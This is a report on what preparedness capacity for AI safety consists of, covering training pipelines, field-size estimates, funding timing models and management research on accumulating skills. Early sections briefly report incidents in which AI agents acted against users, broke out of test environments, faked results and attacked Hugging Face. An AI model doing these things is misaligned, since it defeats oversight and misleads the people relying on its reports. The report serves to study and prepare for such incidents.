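# What preparedness capacity for AI safety consists of

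## What AI safety preparedness capacity is

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers did not intend. Much of the work is technical research. Some researchers study alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers and users actually have. Others study interpretability, which means using a model's internal numbers to work out what it is computing. Evaluators test systems for dangerous abilities and misbehavior, both before and after release. Policy specialists design the laws, standards and company rules that determine what happens when a test reveals a problem.

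Preparedness capacity also includes the ability to investigate what happened after an AI system misbehaves. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had documented 44 such incidents by August 2026, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026). In these incidents, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents.

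The people who do this are employed by AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, government institutes and universities. The mix has changed a good deal. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a chronology of 323 events in the field since 2005, attributes 56% of the events before 2014 to researchers and none to governments. For 2024 to 2026, the shares are 29% for researchers, 26% for industry and 24% for government bodies. These figures cover only the events the compiler collected, so they are better evidence of which groups have entered the field than of which do the most work. The new entrants include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both of which had "safety" in their names until 2025.

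### The six parts

Preparedness capacity is the ability to do AI safety work at short notice, built up before anyone urgently wants the work. Disaster planners have long used a similar idea. *Capacity* (2017), an entry in the glossary of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), covers everything a society can draw on to manage disaster risk, from infrastructure and institutions to skills, leadership and social relationships. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) applies the idea to AI more narrowly, as the US federal government's ability to detect and prepare for urgent threats to national security. The broader sense is more useful here because much of the relevant ability is outside government.

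It has six parts: trained people, organizations, tools, written knowledge, networks and trust.

Training a person can take most of a decade. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Asya, 2026) gives the example of Marius Hobbhahn, who received a copy of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He then earned degrees in cognitive science, computer science and machine learning. He began safety research on the side in 2022 and went through the training program MATS in early 2023. He concluded that nobody was testing models for deception, and founded Apollo Research to do so. As a functioning organization, Apollo can hire, sign a contract with an AI company and put several people on one problem, none of which a talented individual can do alone.

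Tools are the software and computing power the work runs on. METR's evaluation software, for instance, gives an AI agent a task and a computer to work on. Written knowledge is whatever a newcomer can learn by reading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, collects the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, with contributions from more than 100 experts.

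Networks help people find colleagues and hear about problems. Ryan Kidd, who now co-leads MATS, met many future colleagues at a single workshop on AI risk in 2022, according to Asya. Trust makes an organization willing to give access to people it does not control. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying what had gone wrong, as Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Such access requires the company's trust, but also investigators who know what to look for and employers who can spare them for a week.

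### Capacity and output

A team's ability to write its next paper is capacity, while the papers it has already published are output. The two are easy to confuse because output is much easier to count. A group that has published steadily for years can lose most of its capacity in a month if its senior people leave. Its papers still add to capacity as written knowledge, but only to the extent that someone is around who can use them.

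Scholars of government describe the opposite confusion, in which people mistake resources for the ability to act. *Development as Capability Building Foundation for Problem Driven Change* (2026), from Harvard's Building State Capability program, reserves the word "capability" for the power to turn capacity into performance. On this account, a new law creates the potential for new behavior but changes nothing until officials can interpret and enforce it. Williams's *Beyond state capacity* similarly treats capacity as a hypothetical potential that a bureaucracy's actual conduct usually departs from because of internal problems with information and incentives.

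Preparedness capacity here means the ability to do the work, which is closer to what the Harvard program calls capability. So a list of staff, servers and signed agreements can overstate it. An evaluator may have excellent researchers and still produce nothing useful in a crisis if nobody has the authority to reassign them.

### Spending now or investing for later

The idea of building capacity before it is needed owes much to a debate among longtermists, who hold that improving the distant future is among the most important things anyone can do. Resources might do far more good at some times than at others. If such a time is close, it makes sense to spend on current dangers, but if it is far off, it makes sense to invest and leave more for the people alive then.

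The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history." *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) argues against a strong version of that claim. It measures a period's influence by how much good one could expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly in that period rather than investing it. Investing includes spending time to increase the number of people who share one's aims, as well as investing money. Very few of all the people who will ever live can live at the most influential time, so the odds that we do are tiny before we look at any evidence. Later generations have also tended to have more influence than earlier ones, which is evidence against the claim.

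In *The emerging school of patient longtermism* (2020), written for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd grouped this and related work as "patient longtermism". Patient longtermists, he writes, accept that humanity faces serious threats but deny that today's are more pressing than future ones, so they think the main task now is to prepare. Urgent longtermists think a critical period is near or already here, and want to act on particular risks now. Besides MacAskill's argument, Todd cites Phil Trammell's case for saving and growing resources, and Ben Garfinkel's criticism of the best-known argument that AI is an urgent danger.

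Todd lists what a patient longtermist would fund or work on:

- research into which problems will matter most and how to deal with them
- a lasting, steadily growing movement that can take those problems on later
- savings for future longtermists to spend
- career capital, meaning the skills, credentials and connections that let a person do more of the above over a working life.

Todd reports that MacAskill, Trammell and Garfinkel, who made these arguments, were all unsure how seriously to take patient longtermism. Everyone who did take it seriously still wanted to spend something on present problems, usually AI safety and other existential risks, and Garfinkel wanted the field of AI safety to grow. Saving also has risks. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good* (2020) explains that humanity might destroy itself before anyone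 spends the money, or that future people might be so rich that the gift makes no difference.

Todd's text leaves it unclear how far the two camps differ in practice, because its two versions differ on this point. In the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, Todd writes that patient longtermists would spend "much less" on present problems than urgent longtermists would. The version on the 80,000 Hours site says this is not obvious, since work on present problems also helps to build the movement.

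Cotton-Barratt (2020) made a stronger version of this argument in *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later*. A donor who pays for research, training or a book has spent the money, but for the community as a whole most such spending is investment, because it brings in more people and influence later. Cotton-Barratt judged that longtermism had "vastly outperformed the stock market" over twenty years in the resources it had gathered, and so recommended that patient donors give now. That judgment predates the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, which cut off one of the field's large funders and forced some recipients to return grants, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*.

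A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post argued that unusually high returns cannot last forever, so much depends on whether the resources an investment produces keep serving the investor's goals. Cotton-Barratt agreed and added that this might be hard to achieve. In AI safety, a familiar worry is that a researcher trained by a safety fund may end up making AI systems more powerful.

### Why both camps want expertise

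In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord explained why the date of a piece of work affects its value. It is hard to foresee which work will matter years from now. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that others would have solved the problem anyway. That is a reason to leave specific research until later. Changing a community's direction, acquiring lasting skills, and recruiting people who will recruit others all benefit from an early start. General-purpose resources are least affected by the difficulty of prediction, because their owners can use them on whatever the final problem proves to be. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. These guesses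 relied on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away.

Few people in the field now plan around a date that distant. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that human-level AI within three to five years was a serious possibility, and he now works on what he calls "AGI preparedness". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as a human at all kinds of tasks. 80,000 Hours, which published Todd's article, announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put its main effort into AI, and described a "window of opportunity" before laws and norms become fixed. In 2026 it moved its forecast slightly later, and it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

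Expertise still seemed valuable after this change of mind, because people in a crisis mostly use what they already have. *You (yes you) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* (2026) argues this from past emergencies, in which people had no time to think and fell back on strategies they had already worked out. *Case for emergency response teams* lists a policy proposal, a team of experts and a network as things to prepare in advance. Institutions in nuclear safety and pandemic response could build trust in one another over decades of practice, but *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that those in AI governance will have to build it before the event that would normally prompt them to. Even a proposal to stop the most dangerous form of AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes recruiting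 safety researchers, paying for evaluations and building expertise in verification.

People who expect the critical period in 2045 and people who expect it in 2028 both want experts, the first group because there is time for their number to multiply and the second because there will be no time to train any. They disagree about which experts are needed and how long the training may take, since an eight-year path like Hobbhahn's is too long to help in a crisis two years away.

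In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord thinks the field has tilted too far toward quick results. Ord puts the chance of AI transforming the world within five years at about one in five, so a five-year project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord concludes that people probably underrate work that takes five years or more, such as founding organizations and training students, but concedes that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which favors direct work today. A commenter on the LessWrong copy accepted many of Ord's points but still held that most people should focus on the case where AI arrives soon.

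### Does it decay, does it compound, can money buy it quickly?

Money is a useful standard for comparing the other parts of capacity. It keeps its value if someone invests it soundly, it grows by what Ord puts at a few percent a year after inflation, and its owner can spend it the same day. If money could buy every other part of capacity on demand, the sensible plan would be to save and wait. *Some thoughts on Patient Longtermism* asks, "What sorts of things store and accumulate impact potential?" That question covers whether something lasts and whether it grows, but a planner also needs to know how quickly it can be used.

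The value of building a part of preparedness capacity early depends partly on whether it decays and how much upkeep it needs. Ord counts a skill as a good early investment only if the improvement lasts and needs little upkeep. A testing tool written for one generation of AI models may need rewriting for the next, which would make an early start less useful than it seems.

Capacity can also compound, meaning that having some makes it easier to get more. The standard example is recruitment. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that one good hour spent developing talent can enable many hours of direct work, and the people who join may recruit others. Ord expected this kind of growth to reach double-digit percentages a year, then level off once the easiest people to reach had joined. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

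The third question is whether a part can be bought quickly once money is no obstacle. Governments often can't do this. Days matter in a crisis, but federal hiring in the United States typically takes months, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity*. Deep research can be slow even without bureaucracy, because each step depends on the one before. Ord compares it to building a skyscraper one story at a time, though he was unsure how many years of lead time this implies.

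The answers matter most in combination. A part that is slow to obtain but decays slowly should be built early, and is cheap to maintain. A part that is slow to obtain and decays fast needs funding every year, including years when nobody seems to need it. If money can buy a part within a week, a reserve fund is enough. The third question may soon get a practical test. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expects donors from Anthropic to make far more money available for AI safety very soon.

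## How capacity accumulates, decays and resists haste

Management scholars worked on similar questions in the 1980s, when they tried to explain why some companies stay ahead of rivals with just as much money. Jay Barney argued in 1986 that firms buy what they need for a strategy in "strategic factor markets". If these markets work well, a resource's price roughly equals what it will earn, so a firm can only get ahead through luck or by knowing something other buyers don't.

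Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, argued that firms cannot buy many important resources. An employer can hire general labor, but workers develop firm-specific skills on the job. A business school known for its teaching cannot buy a reputation for research. A company cannot buy its customers' trust either, a point they take from the economist Kenneth Arrow. A firm that lacks such an asset has to accumulate it by following consistent policies over time.

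They compare this to filling a bathtub. The water level is the stock, for example a company's research know-how. Research spending flows in through the tap, and outdated know-how leaks out. Anyone can turn the tap in a second, but the level takes time to change.

If a foundation tripled its grants for AI evaluation today, the world would have no more competent evaluators tomorrow. A single nonprofit could grow faster by hiring people away from others, but this wouldn't increase the number of skilled people in the field as a whole, which has to accumulate them over time.

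Barney (1989), in *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, replied that accumulation "extends and complements, rather than limits" the market model. Building an asset over many years also has a cost, which a firm can compare with the value of the strategies the asset makes possible. Dierickx and Cool had already granted much of this in a footnote, where they say that Barney's argument about competition for resources also applies to competition in building them. Barney's point implies that being unable to buy something quickly isn't enough reason to start building it now, because it also has to be worth the years of spending.

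### Five properties of accumulated assets

Dierickx and Cool asked how hard it is for rivals to copy a leading firm's assets. In AI safety, copying is mostly welcome, since the public gains if ten organizations can do what only one can do now. The properties that make a firm's assets hard to copy are therefore obstacles here. Dierickx and Cool name five such properties and warn that many accumulation processes lack them, so each part of capacity is worth checking separately.

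**Time compression diseconomies** are the losses that come from squeezing the same effort into less time. Dierickx and Cool give the example of business students, who may learn less in a one-year program than in a two-year program even if the school doubles every input except time. Much of an AI evaluator's skill probably comes from finding out which earlier suspicions were right. An evaluator who works on ten investigations at once may therefore repeat a mistake in all ten that they could have corrected after the first if they had worked in sequence.

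This report refers to **asset mass efficiencies** as compounding. A firm that already has a lot of know-how is often better placed to make the next breakthrough. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, give an example from AI safety: a group with a good reputation may win further trust more easily and get opportunities that are closed to others. They add that the effect can reverse if outsiders become suspicious of a group that seems to be amassing power.

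**Interconnectedness** means that the growth of one stock depends on the level of another. Companies get many ideas for new products from their customers, so a firm without a large service network may struggle to develop its technology. Similarly, people who build tools for testing AI learn a lot from seeing where the tools fail on real systems. If they have no access to the leading models, their tools are likely to fall behind.

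**Asset erosion** is the decay of a stock. Know-how goes out of date, and customers forget a brand or are replaced by new ones who have never heard of it. Organizational forgetting causes some of the loss, but a stock can also shrink without it. Cook and Corlouer point out that a safety group's influence over an AI company loses value if that company falls behind its competitors.

**Causal ambiguity** means that even an asset's owners may not know how they came to have it. Dierickx and Cool compare drug research to playing slot machines, where a firm's existing stocks of assets set the odds on its machine. A funder who wanted ten more organizations like Apollo Research would face this problem, because it is hard to say which parts of its founder Marius Hobbhahn's path other founders would need to repeat.

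An asset can also lose its value because something else does the same job. Xerox's extensive service network for its copiers was a strong advantage until Canon designed machines that needed much less service. Specialists in testing today's AI models could likewise find their skills less needed if developers learned to build models that were much easier to check, though everyone else would benefit.

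### Building early or waiting

A simple formula captures the conflict between decay and haste:

S(t+1) = (1−d)·S(t) + I^b

Here S(t) is the stock at the start of year t, d is the decay rate and I is the year's spending. The exponent b sets the penalty on haste. There is no penalty if b is 1, but if b is lower, doubling a year's spending less than doubles the amount it adds to the stock. With b = 0.5, the value used below, a funder has to spend four times as much in a year to add twice as much.

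Suppose a funder has 4 units of money and knows that the stock, which decays by 10% a year, will be needed in four years. If the funder spends one unit a year, the stock is 1 after the first year, then 1.9, 2.71 and 3.44. If the funder instead waits and spends all 4 units in the last year, the stock is only 2, the square root of 4.

With a decay rate of 50%, one unit a year gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and finally 1.875, so waiting is slightly better. The two plans do equally well at a decay rate of about 46%. The last column shows that the funder could do better than either.

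| Decay rate | One unit a year | All 4 units in the last year | Best possible split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.44 | 2 | 3.46 |
| 30% | 2.53 | 2 | 2.72 |
| 50% | 1.875 | 2 | 2.30 |

When decay is slow, spending evenly is nearly as good as the best split. When the stock loses half its value every year, the best plan puts about 3 units into the last year and most of the rest into the year before, so it is still worth starting a little before the deadline.

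The result in this example depends mostly on the penalty on haste. Without it, spending 4 units in the last year would add 4 to the stock, which beats spreading the money out at any decay rate above zero. Decay alone is always a reason to wait if the funder knows when the capacity will be needed, but a funder who waits and gets no warning will have built none.

Decay matters even more for upkeep. At a decay rate of 10%, a stock of 2 loses 0.2 a year, which costs 0.04 units of money to replace. At 50% it loses 1 a year, which costs 1 unit to replace, or 25 times as much. The 0.04 figure is unrealistically low, because that amount might not pay for even one person. The formula has no minimum size, so it overstates what very small budgets can achieve.

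For AI safety, the available values of b and d are guesses. Cook and Corlouer built a larger model with the same features to work out how fast funders should spend. It tracks a stock of research, which includes knowledge and skilled researchers, and a stock of influence over how AI is developed. They set the exponent on spending at 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, and assumed that research loses about 3% of its value a year and influence loses half every 2.8 years. With those numbers, the simple formula gives about 3.8 for steady spending on research, compared with 1.5 for a last-year rush. For influence, it gives about 2.9 and 1.3.

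I would not rely on these figures, and neither would Cook, who supplied them and reports spending as little as five minutes on some.

The 3% figure is also more optimistic than another of Cook's guesses, that 1% to 30% of the research on 2022's language models would still be useful in 2050, which implies a loss of roughly 4% to 15% a year.

If the exponent of 0.3 is roughly right, spending ten times as much money in one year would only about double the field's research gains that year. Part of the reason is that funders pay for the best projects first, which has little to do with how fast people learn. Cook and Corlouer thought that funders in 2022 had too few people to vet grants and too few projects that could absorb large sums, and that funding new projects could ease both shortages. So a field can act in advance, for instance by training grantmakers, to reduce some of the losses from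 spending quickly.

They concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year, when the actual rate was at most 3%. Spending late can still help. In one version of the model, funders get a warning shortly before AGI arrives and spend a tenth of their money in the following six months, which raises the quantity the model maximizes, roughly the chance that AGI goes well, by 36%. But savings can also be lost. The estimate of available money included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which collapsed the next month.

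### Compounding and critical mass

Compounding needs one more term:

S(t+1) = (1−d+g)·S(t) + I^b

The new term, g, is the proportion by which the existing stock adds to itself each year, for example when researchers train newcomers as part of their ordinary work. If decay is 50% and g is 20%, the stock loses a net 30% a year, and spending one unit a year now leaves 2.53, more than waiting does. If decay is 10% and g is 20%, the stock grows even without any spending. Spending one unit a year then leaves 4.64. Spending all 4 units in the first year leaves 2.66, which is still more than spending them all in the last year leaves.

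It is uncertain whether AI safety research compounds like this, and Cook and Corlouer give reasons on both sides. As a field matures, it may attract more talented people and break its problems into pieces that newcomers can handle. But progress may come to depend on a few problems that only a few people can solve, and newcomers have more to read before they can contribute. Cook and Corlouer guess that these effects cancel out for research, but that influence compounds.

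Sometimes compounding only starts above a certain size. For example, two experienced researchers who spend all day on urgent work have no time to train anyone. Suppose a stock decays by 20% a year and grows by 30% a year only when it is above 3. With no outside spending, a stock of 3.1 grows to about 5 in five years, while a stock of 2.9 shrinks to less than 1. People usually call this threshold critical mass. Dierickx and Cool mention it when discussing dealer networks, where getting the first foothold may be the hardest part of entering a new region.

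Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, looked for critical mass in the results of the UK's 2008 assessment of university research. They think size matters because people improve one another's work. A group of N people contains N(N−1)/2 pairs, so the number of possible collaborations grows much faster than the group does, but in a large enough group people can no longer keep up with all their colleagues. Across 45 applied mathematics groups, quality per person rose with size up to about 12 or 13 people and then leveled off. In physics it leveled off at about 25.

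They put critical mass at half these sizes, or about 6 people in applied mathematics and 13 in physics. Above that point, a new member does more for the discipline by joining the group than by joining a large one. Below it, they consider a group vulnerable in the long run. In their model, quality rises steadily on both sides of critical mass, with no jump at that point. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later paper on the same model, reports that several citation analyses found no evidence for the usual idea that groups below some threshold do poor work.

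Good groups also attract more people, which may explain some of the pattern. Kenna and Berche accept this but don't think it is the main cause. The evidence is therefore better for a gradual benefit from having colleagues than for a sharp threshold. If AI safety teams are similar, a funder who can pay for three more researchers should probably add them to a team of eight rather than start a new team of three or enlarge a team of sixty. However, university assessments mostly measure the quality of published research, and a team that writes excellent papers may still be slow in an emergency.

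### Bottlenecks

Suppose an evaluator has enough staff for 30 assessments a year, tools for 10 and access for 2. It will complete 2, one-fifteenth of what its staffing alone would suggest. Doubling the staff or improving the tools would not change that. If AI companies granted access for 10 assessments, the evaluator would complete 10 with the same staff, and its tools would then be the limit.

The shortage of access also slows the improvement of staff and tools over time. Staff who could handle 30 assessments have only 2 to learn from, and their tools get little use on real systems. Dierickx and Cool use the term "interconnectedness" for this effect, in which a low level of one stock slows the growth of the others.

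Real bottlenecks are usually less strict. Skilled people can make up for poor tools by doing more by hand, though skill can't replace a company's permission to test its unreleased model. Cook and Corlouer's model lets users choose how far research and influence can substitute for each other. If the two are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money goes to research, which is cheaper. If they are very poor substitutes, funders have to spend quickly on influence, because Cook and Corlouer estimate that the field has much less influence than research.

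A sudden increase in funding can worsen the imbalance, because the money tends to go to whatever is easiest to buy and the bottleneck is likely to be something that isn't for sale.

### Is haste really expensive?

The case for building capacity early depends heavily on the penalty for haste. Dierickx and Cool cite studies from the 1960s as evidence of this penalty, and note that crash research programs typically achieve less than slower ones. More recent evidence is mixed.

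*Time Compression (Dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) estimates how the costs of 459 oil and gas investment projects around the world between 1997 and 2010 would have changed if firms had completed them faster. About 88% would have cost less, with an average saving of $6.3 million for each month gained, and the other 12% would have cost more. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida think such penalties for haste are rarer than the literature had assumed. Larger firms and those with more experienced managers tended to handle speed better.

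By contrast, Srikanth, Anand and Stan (2021) found in *The origins of time compression diseconomies* that UK fertility clinics that gained experience faster improved their success rates less as that experience grew. The difference was larger among clinics that mainly treated complex cases. This is a correlation, and the clinics that gained experience fastest may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their results.

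Some of the conflict between the two studies arises because they measure different things. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida measured the cost of finishing a project, while Srikanth and colleagues measured how much an organization learns from its work. A new laboratory could finish its building early and under budget and still need years to become good at research.

For the parts of AI safety that depend on judgment, the clinics are the better comparison. Testing an advanced AI model is complex work that requires several kinds of specialist, and the next model may behave differently from the last. Evaluators may find it even harder than the clinics to learn quickly, however many assessments they take on, because their feedback is slower. A clinic finds out fairly soon whether a treatment has worked, but an evaluator who misses a dangerous behavior may not find out for a long time, if ever.

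Oil and gas projects are a better guide to things like office space, computing equipment and paperwork. When a government agency takes months to hire someone, the applicant learns nothing by waiting, so hiring faster would lose nothing of value. So it makes little sense to use one value of b for everything an evaluator needs.

Srikanth and colleagues also found that the penalty for rapid growth was smaller at clinics that employed an integrator, someone who coordinates the different specialists involved in a treatment. An AI evaluator that expects a surge in demand could hire an integrator before it hires the specialists.

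## Trained people

No license or single degree qualifies a person to work on AI safety. Most people enter through courses and short programs that take weeks or months, then spend years learning the rest on the job from whoever supervises them. The number of experienced people available to supervise limits how many newcomers can train on the job at once.

### From first interest to supervising others

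Interest often starts at university. Asya describes Gabe, who received a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's survival, when he arrived at Harvard. He joined seven to ten students who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss such threats. He later attended a winter bootcamp on interpretability and applied for a summer internship at Redwood Research. He then ran Harvard's AI safety student group before joining OpenAI.

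An introductory course or reading group usually takes a few hours a week for a month or two. The next step is often a fellowship, in which a person does research under a mentor, usually with a stipend. Fellowships commonly last three months, though some last six. Larkin (2026) notes in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that programs run once or twice a year and have short application windows, so anyone who misses one may wait many months for the next. A few programs are for experts in other fields. The Anthropic Residency, for example, takes established technical leaders for six weeks to six months.

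After a fellowship, researchers take a junior post, where someone else chooses the question and notices when a result looks wrong. To work independently, they need what researchers call taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing and how much time each deserves. Employers find taste hard to judge. MATS Research, the nonprofit that runs the MATS program, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that three months is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

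People who arrive with scientific training can advance much faster. Ryan Kidd returned to the idea of AI risk around 2020, during a physics PhD, and was co-leading MATS by late 2022. Even Marius Hobbhahn, whose path took eight years, spent most of that time on degrees that would also have prepared him for other careers. Much of the time it takes to train a senior researcher therefore goes to ordinary scientific education, which universities provide whether or not anyone funds AI safety.

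### Counting the field

Estimates of the field's size use full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half-time on safety count as one. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated a total of about 400, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy. A 2025 update by the same person raised the total to about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. Taken at face value, these estimates imply growth of about 40% a year.

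The compiler found organizations with the help of an AI search tool, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The results depend a good deal on such judgments. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The non-technical list gives 25 people to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. In the discussion of the 2022 count, 5 had seemed a good conservative figure for the center, and after the update one of its staff said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 belonged on the list.

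Nearly 300 of the 489 people on the new non-technical list are at organizations that already existed in 2022. Some of those organizations have surely grown since, but the rise from 100 to 500 probably also reflects a more thorough search. The technical figures look steadier, and a curve fitted to them for 2010 to 2025 shows growth of 21% a year.

The count also misses people. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that a lot of safety work happens in places that don't describe themselves as AI safety organizations, particularly universities. The researcher also said that the center had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. The figure of 1,100 is best read as a rough count of people at known AI safety organizations, and the number who do safety work is probably higher.

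MATS commissioned a fuller count in the spring of 2026. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by the contractor who did the work, gives no total and leaves the results to a formal report from MATS, but it explains why counting is hard. Adding up staff lists would count one funder four times, because that person held senior positions at four organizations, and would miss the contractor, who was on none of the lists. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers working on many global problems, devotes perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort to AI risk, and it is debatable whether a fifth of its staff should count as part of the field.

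### Many juniors, few seniors

According to an April 2026 review of the field's hiring needs, 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to complete AI safety research fellowships that year, about twice the size of the whole field in the 2025 count. Many programs accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. There will be fewer new researchers than fellows, because some people do more than one fellowship and others leave the field afterward. The reviewer had worked in AI safety for only four months and relied heavily on a few organizations that publish a lot, especially MATS.

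Even with so many fellows, the review found shortages of senior researchers, research managers, heads of operations and grantmakers. MATS describes its research managers as people who guide, coordinate and support researchers. A good research manager need not be a great researcher. A head of operations builds the hiring, payroll and management systems an organization needs to grow, so a vacancy in that role can keep several research posts empty. The review cites an estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide, who together hand out hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

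The shortage of seniors makes it harder to train the large supply of juniors. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people before quality drops, according to MATS Research. Organizations short of supervisors therefore hire people who need little supervision and turn away juniors who might have become good with help. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found that 46% of the open posts at eight AI safety organizations had explicitly senior titles, many times the share marked as entry-level. An organization that trains juniors also bears an expense that may benefit other employers, since the juniors can leave for better-paid jobs.

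This corrects itself slowly. Suppose the field has 100 senior people who each take on 2 trainees a year. Half of the trainees soon leave, and the rest become senior after 4 years. Two trainees per senior person is roughly the ratio in a single MATS cohort, which has more than 100 fellows and more than 50 mentors, but MATS runs several cohorts a year.

| End of year | Senior people | People still in training |
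| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 200 | 300 |
| 6 | 400 | 600 |
| 8 | 700 | 1,200 |

The field seems to grow quickly for the first three years, but all of the growth is in juniors. A donor with unlimited money at the start could not add any home-grown seniors before the end of year 4, but could affect how many there are by then. If better pay persuaded three-quarters of the trainees to stay, the field would have 250 seniors at the end of year 4. If each senior took on 4 trainees with no loss of quality, it would have 300, but the people MATS Research interviewed doubt that seniors can supervise that many.

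Losses multiply in the same way. If AI companies hired away 20 of the 100 seniors at the start, the other 80 would train fewer people, and the field would have 160 seniors at the end of year 4. That is 40 fewer than if the 20 had stayed, twice the number who left.

### Experienced people from other fields

Organizations can hire some of their senior researchers from other fields instead of training them all. In July 2026, the University of Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won the most prestigious award in mathematics and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). Someone like Tsimerman already knows how to choose and pursue a research problem, and mainly has to learn about AI systems and how they go wrong.

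Many less famous people are trying to make a similar move. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals seeking to enter the field. These professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as law, government and technology. One organization received 670 applications for one post. Yet positions stay open for months, and METR also had unfilled posts when demand rose in 2026. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

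Slow hiring therefore explains part of the shortage, and employers could speed it up in an emergency. But they have some reason to be cautious, since one organization found that candidates with impressive résumés in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials. The interviews give more weight to the applicants' side, and most of these applicants came forward after reading an earlier article about hiring problems, so they may have had a harder time than other applicants.

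How well experience transfers depends on the job. According to the April review, organizations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but people who run training programs need to know the field well. Grantmaking teams have grown quickly from a small base. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) tripled its technical AI safety team over the same period. Some grantmakers start soon after their degrees, although others argue that the work requires years of experience in the field.

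### Whether the programs change careers

Coefficient Giving pays for many of the field's training programs. Its capacity-building team, where Asya works, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2023 the team surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers. Of the 329 respondents, 60% named at least one program or organization the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named conferences on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Only 2% named MATS, which was still new.

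Respondents wrote their own answers, which is better than giving them a list of programs to tick. But the survey reached people who had stayed in the field or looked promising, and left out those who went to a few meetings and lost interest, so a funder can't use it to estimate what share of a program's participants end up working on AI safety. It also had no comparison group. A student who already worries about AI is more likely both to join a university group and to take a job in the field later, and may sincerely credit the group with a decision they would have made anyway. The foundation was also asking about its own grants, and Asya cites the results in an essay urging more people to do this kind of work.

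MATS reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. But MATS chooses applicants who are already keen and able, so many of them might have done so without the program.

A better test would compare the later careers of applicants who narrowly missed a place with those of applicants who narrowly got one. Programs that accept fewer than 3% of applicants should have plenty of near misses. According to the April review, even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so the two groups should be fairly similar. If most of the rejected applicants ended up in AI safety anyway, the programs would be adding fewer people to the field than the survey implies, though they might still help people enter it sooner.

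### Unused skill and outdated knowledge

People lose skills they don't practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on this loss. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, so a typical trainee would do worse than about nine in ten of the group had done at the end of training. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demand accuracy than on those that demand speed.

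Many studies of this kind test skills that people learned in a short course, so they may overestimate how much an expert with ten years of practice would lose. An evaluator who tests models every week is unlikely to lose that skill. Skills that even active evaluators seldom use, such as investigating a serious incident inside a company, are more likely to fade. So are the skills of a reserve of former researchers who have moved to other work and expect to return in a crisis. Both groups could hold occasional drills, as emergency services do.

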